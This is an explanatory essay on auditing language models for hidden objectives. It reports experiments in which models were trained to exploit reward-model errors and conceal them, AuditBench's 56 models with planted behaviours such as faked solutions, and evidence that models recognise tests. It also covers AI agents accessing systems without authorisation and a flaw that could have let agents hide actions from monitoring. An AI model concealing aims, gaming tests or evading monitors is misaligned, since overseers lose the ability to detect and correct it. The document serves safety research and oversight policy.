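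For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have such an aim and asked four teams to find it. The teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model. Three of them found the aim. Because the researchers already knew it, they could check the teams' conclusions.

### How the researchers planted the aim

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The optimiser adjusts the chatbot to earn higher predicted ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can raise its rating by exploiting those mistakes, much as the boat in CoastRunners scored points by circling in a lagoon.

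Marks and colleagues brought this about in three steps:

1. They trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make. One such error was a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, whether or not it suited the dish.
2. They trained the model to exploit some of these errors in its answers.
3. They trained it to conceal the aim from people who tried to draw it out.

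The finished model also exploited errors that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting in training. It had therefore learned a general tendency to produce whatever the documents claimed reward models rate highly, rather than just a narrow habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

Three of the teams could inspect the model's parameters and its training data. The fourth, which could only query the model and read its answers, did not find the aim. One team's failure is weak evidence that queries are not enough, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor and colleagues, 2025). Auditors in that study looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and query access was again not enough.

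### Searching the data and questioning the model

An auditor with the training data can search it for the cause of odd behaviour. If she notices chocolate in a recipe for soup, she can search the data for "chocolate" and find a document on what reward models prefer. That document would be a probable cause of the odd recipe. The method suits this experiment very well because the model learned its aim from documents that described it. An aim that a model developed by trial and error might not appear in any document.

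Asking the model directly was unlikely to work, because the researchers had trained it to conceal its aim when asked. But a chatbot is a text predictor that has learned to write the assistant's side of a conversation, and the training to conceal the aim mostly affects that side. Marks and colleagues therefore had the model write the user's next message, by ending the prompt with the marker that opens a user's turn. They also removed the chat format and had the model continue plain text. In both cases, the model may produce information that it would not give as the assistant.

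### How a sparse autoencoder works

A team with the model's parameters can also study its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that learns to split each list into parts that people can label.

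1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations *x* at one layer.
2. An encoder turns each *x* into a much longer list *f*, whose entries are called features. In a common version, *f* = max(0, *W*<sub>e</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>e</sub>), so no feature can be negative.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features: *x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>.
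4. An optimiser adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*<sub>i</sub> as small as possible. The first part measures how badly the rebuilt list differs from the original. The second charges a price, *λ*, for using features, which keeps most of them at zero.
5. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "recipes" or "flattery".
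6. An auditor runs the language model on a new prompt and reads the labels of the features that are active.

The penalty in step 4 largely determines which features are used to describe the activations. In an invented example, the activations are only two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has three features, which point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7*λ*. The third can do it alone with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5*λ*. The optimiser selects the third feature because its penalty is smaller. If that feature is strongest on passages about ratings, the auditor learns that the model was processing something to do with ratings.

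She still doesn't know why, because a feature for ratings would also be active if the user had asked about restaurant reviews. The feature's label is someone's guess from a sample of passages. The rebuilt activations also never match the originals perfectly, and researchers can't see whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To get better evidence than the label that a feature matters, they can strengthen or suppress it and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

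### Fifty-six altered models

Marks and colleagues studied one model with one hidden aim, and they could not repeat the game with the same teams once those teams knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them Anthropic staff or participants in its fellowship programme, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and had it audit many more models.

The researchers altered Meta's Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gave only positive feedback to people who claimed to work at Anthropic, one quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways, from documents describing it or from conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using examples of evasive answers either alone or with a penalty for confessing. This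 produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in all.

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 runs per model with each tool.

| What the agent could use | Share of runs that succeeded |
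|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the auditor supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools needs access to activations, which seems to count against the lesson of the first experiment, but they do require more control than an ordinary chat window gives, because the auditor must write part of the model's answer or remove the chat format. Without a helper to write varied prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. An auditor's "query access" can therefore mean very different things depending on which queries the company allows and how many. The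 agent also often failed to use the tools, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Sparse autoencoders added little on average, though they helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version trained on documents and examples of evasive answers, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, where it got ideas for questions from features for regulation and criticism of government. It found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs by supplying the opening words of answers. In another case, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model was faking solutions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent, or a person, might have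 made better use of the clue.

How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent on models trained on documents and examples of evasive answers, but 22.2 percent on models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Marks and colleagues had also used invented documents, so their three successful teams may have had one of the easier tasks.

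### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, introduces a newer and different tool for looking inside a model. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the processing that the lens shows to the thoughts a person can describe and control, not to the brain activity that keeps her upright.

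The researchers measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the final layer's activations at the same and later points in the text. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> for layer ℓ. For activations *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>, the lens then computes

lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>))

*W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for every token. Norm rescales the activations, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, rather than those that happen to affect the next word in one text. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt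 or the answer.

The researchers had trained two models to misbehave, and the lens showed signs of what each was doing. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the model trained to appease the biases of reward models, the aim that Marks and colleagues had planted. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in the model disposed to write malicious code. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, and when the researchers suppressed these concepts, harmful behaviour sometimes emerged that the tests had not shown. This last result is the most important for auditors, because it suggests that a model can pass a test partly by recognising that it is being tested, which behavioural testing alone would not reveal.

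The lens cannot show that a model has no such concepts. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the paper describes extensions for longer words and phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it misses most of a model's internal features. The researchers call it approximate and incomplete. They also knew what they had trained the two models to do, which made it easy to recognise "reward" and "bias" as signs of an aim. In an unfamiliar model, the same words might appear only because someone had asked about economics.

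### When a search finds nothing

All these experiments have the same weakness. The experimenters knew there was something to find and could check every answer against it. The auditor of a commercial model has no known answer to check against, so if she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the model has no hidden aim or her tools missed one.

How far a fruitless search should reassure her depends on how often it finds aims that exist. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden aim before the search, and *d* the share of such aims that the search detects. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after it finds nothing is

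*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose her estimate starts at 10 percent, an invented figure. With the average detection rate on the hardest models in AuditBench, 22.2 percent, a fruitless search lowers it only to 8.0 percent. With the best tool's overall rate, 58 percent, it falls to 4.5 percent. With the best result on any group of models, 86.6 percent, it falls to 1.5 percent. Repeating the search adds less evidence than the first search did, because a tool that misses a behaviour once may miss it every time for the same reason.

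Nobody knows which of these rates applies to a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because they planted each behaviour through brief additional training, which leaves recognisable traces. An aim that developed gradually over a long training run could be harder to find. The success rates also do not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. When the researchers adjusted activations to make models more honest, many reported faults they did not have.

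The experiments give auditors a way to measure how well their tools work. Before auditors examine a new model, its developer could plant several behaviours in copies of it and have them try to find these without being told what they are. The share they found would estimate how likely the same tools are to detect a hidden aim in the real model, but only if that aim resembled the planted ones.

### What the law asks of developers

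In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These incidents are evidence that the methods models find for themselves matter outside the laboratory.

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most powerful models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits will take place every year from 2028 and cover the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for complying. The details here come from a text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the signed version. The Act covers companies with revenue above $500 million, and models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing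 operations to train. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around its oversight. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied.

An auditor can therefore do everything the law requires without searching a model for hidden aims. She would check whether the company followed its own framework, and would need to check for a search only if the framework promised one. The bill gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but a company could argue that checking compliance does not require its training data. The company could also insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no copies. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion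 in damage, so an aim that made a model treat job applicants unfairly would not qualify.

Publication is also limited, because the company publishes the auditor's report with redactions and, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy. The Dutch welfare cases had a similar weakness, since outsiders depended on what the organisation chose to show them. The bill's rules on independence are stronger. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

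California has focused on who the auditors are. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one setting out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity. According to a pre-signing digest published by CalMatters, the registry bill would bar registered auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers and allow the state to remove auditors that break the rules. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does not by itself give qualified ones access to a company's models.

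### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, because the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. It adds that such testing misses the company's monitoring and procedures, and that models may recognise the tests. Apollo sells evaluations and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the Jacobian lens results support its claim that models may recognise tests.

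In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

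Other evaluators get less. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and is paying for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

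On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Sheshadri and colleagues had used Goodfire's sparse autoencoders. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

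### Safety cases before training

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to the development of AI systems, on the view that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build as well as to release.

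In September 2026, OpenAI proposed working towards safety cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguard: training that does not reward misbehaviour, containment, and monitoring. Developers would check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced them and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

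A developer's safety case could argue that the model has no hidden aim, or that a hidden aim would do little harm because the model cannot reach the internet and monitors would catch it if it tried. The first argument depends on how well the developer can search for hidden aims, and the detection rates in AuditBench are far too low to support it. OpenAI relies heavily on the second argument during training because it says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. The second argument is sounder at present because outsiders can test containment by attacking it. It gets weaker once the company releases the model, since a useful agent needs access to other systems.

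OpenAI went further on 30 November, proposing that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would be based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one common benchmark. Perplexity can help compare models' abilities, but two models with the same perplexity may have very different aims.

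### Whether the access is enough

The three successful teams in the first experiment had the model's parameters and its training data. AuditBench adds that auditors without either can still find a good deal if they control the format of their queries and can run many queries. The verdicts in this table are judgements based on those results.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Enough to repeat the searches? |
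|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Materials needed to check compliance | Probably not, unless the company's framework promises such a search |
| California's registry | No access to a company's models | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools like those of the company's risk teams, and contact with staff | Probably |
| OpenAI's assessors | Less than employee-level access, in Mowshowitz's view | Depends on each agreement |
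| Safety cases | Nothing, unless the developer shares the evidence | Only if it does |

Auditors get the least access to the models themselves under the legal requirements and the most under a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic could end or narrow METR's access, and no law would require it to give anyone else access on the same terms.

METR and Redwood Research have shown that inside access can uncover faults the company has missed. In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses in its internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two organizations said they had not verified the fixes.
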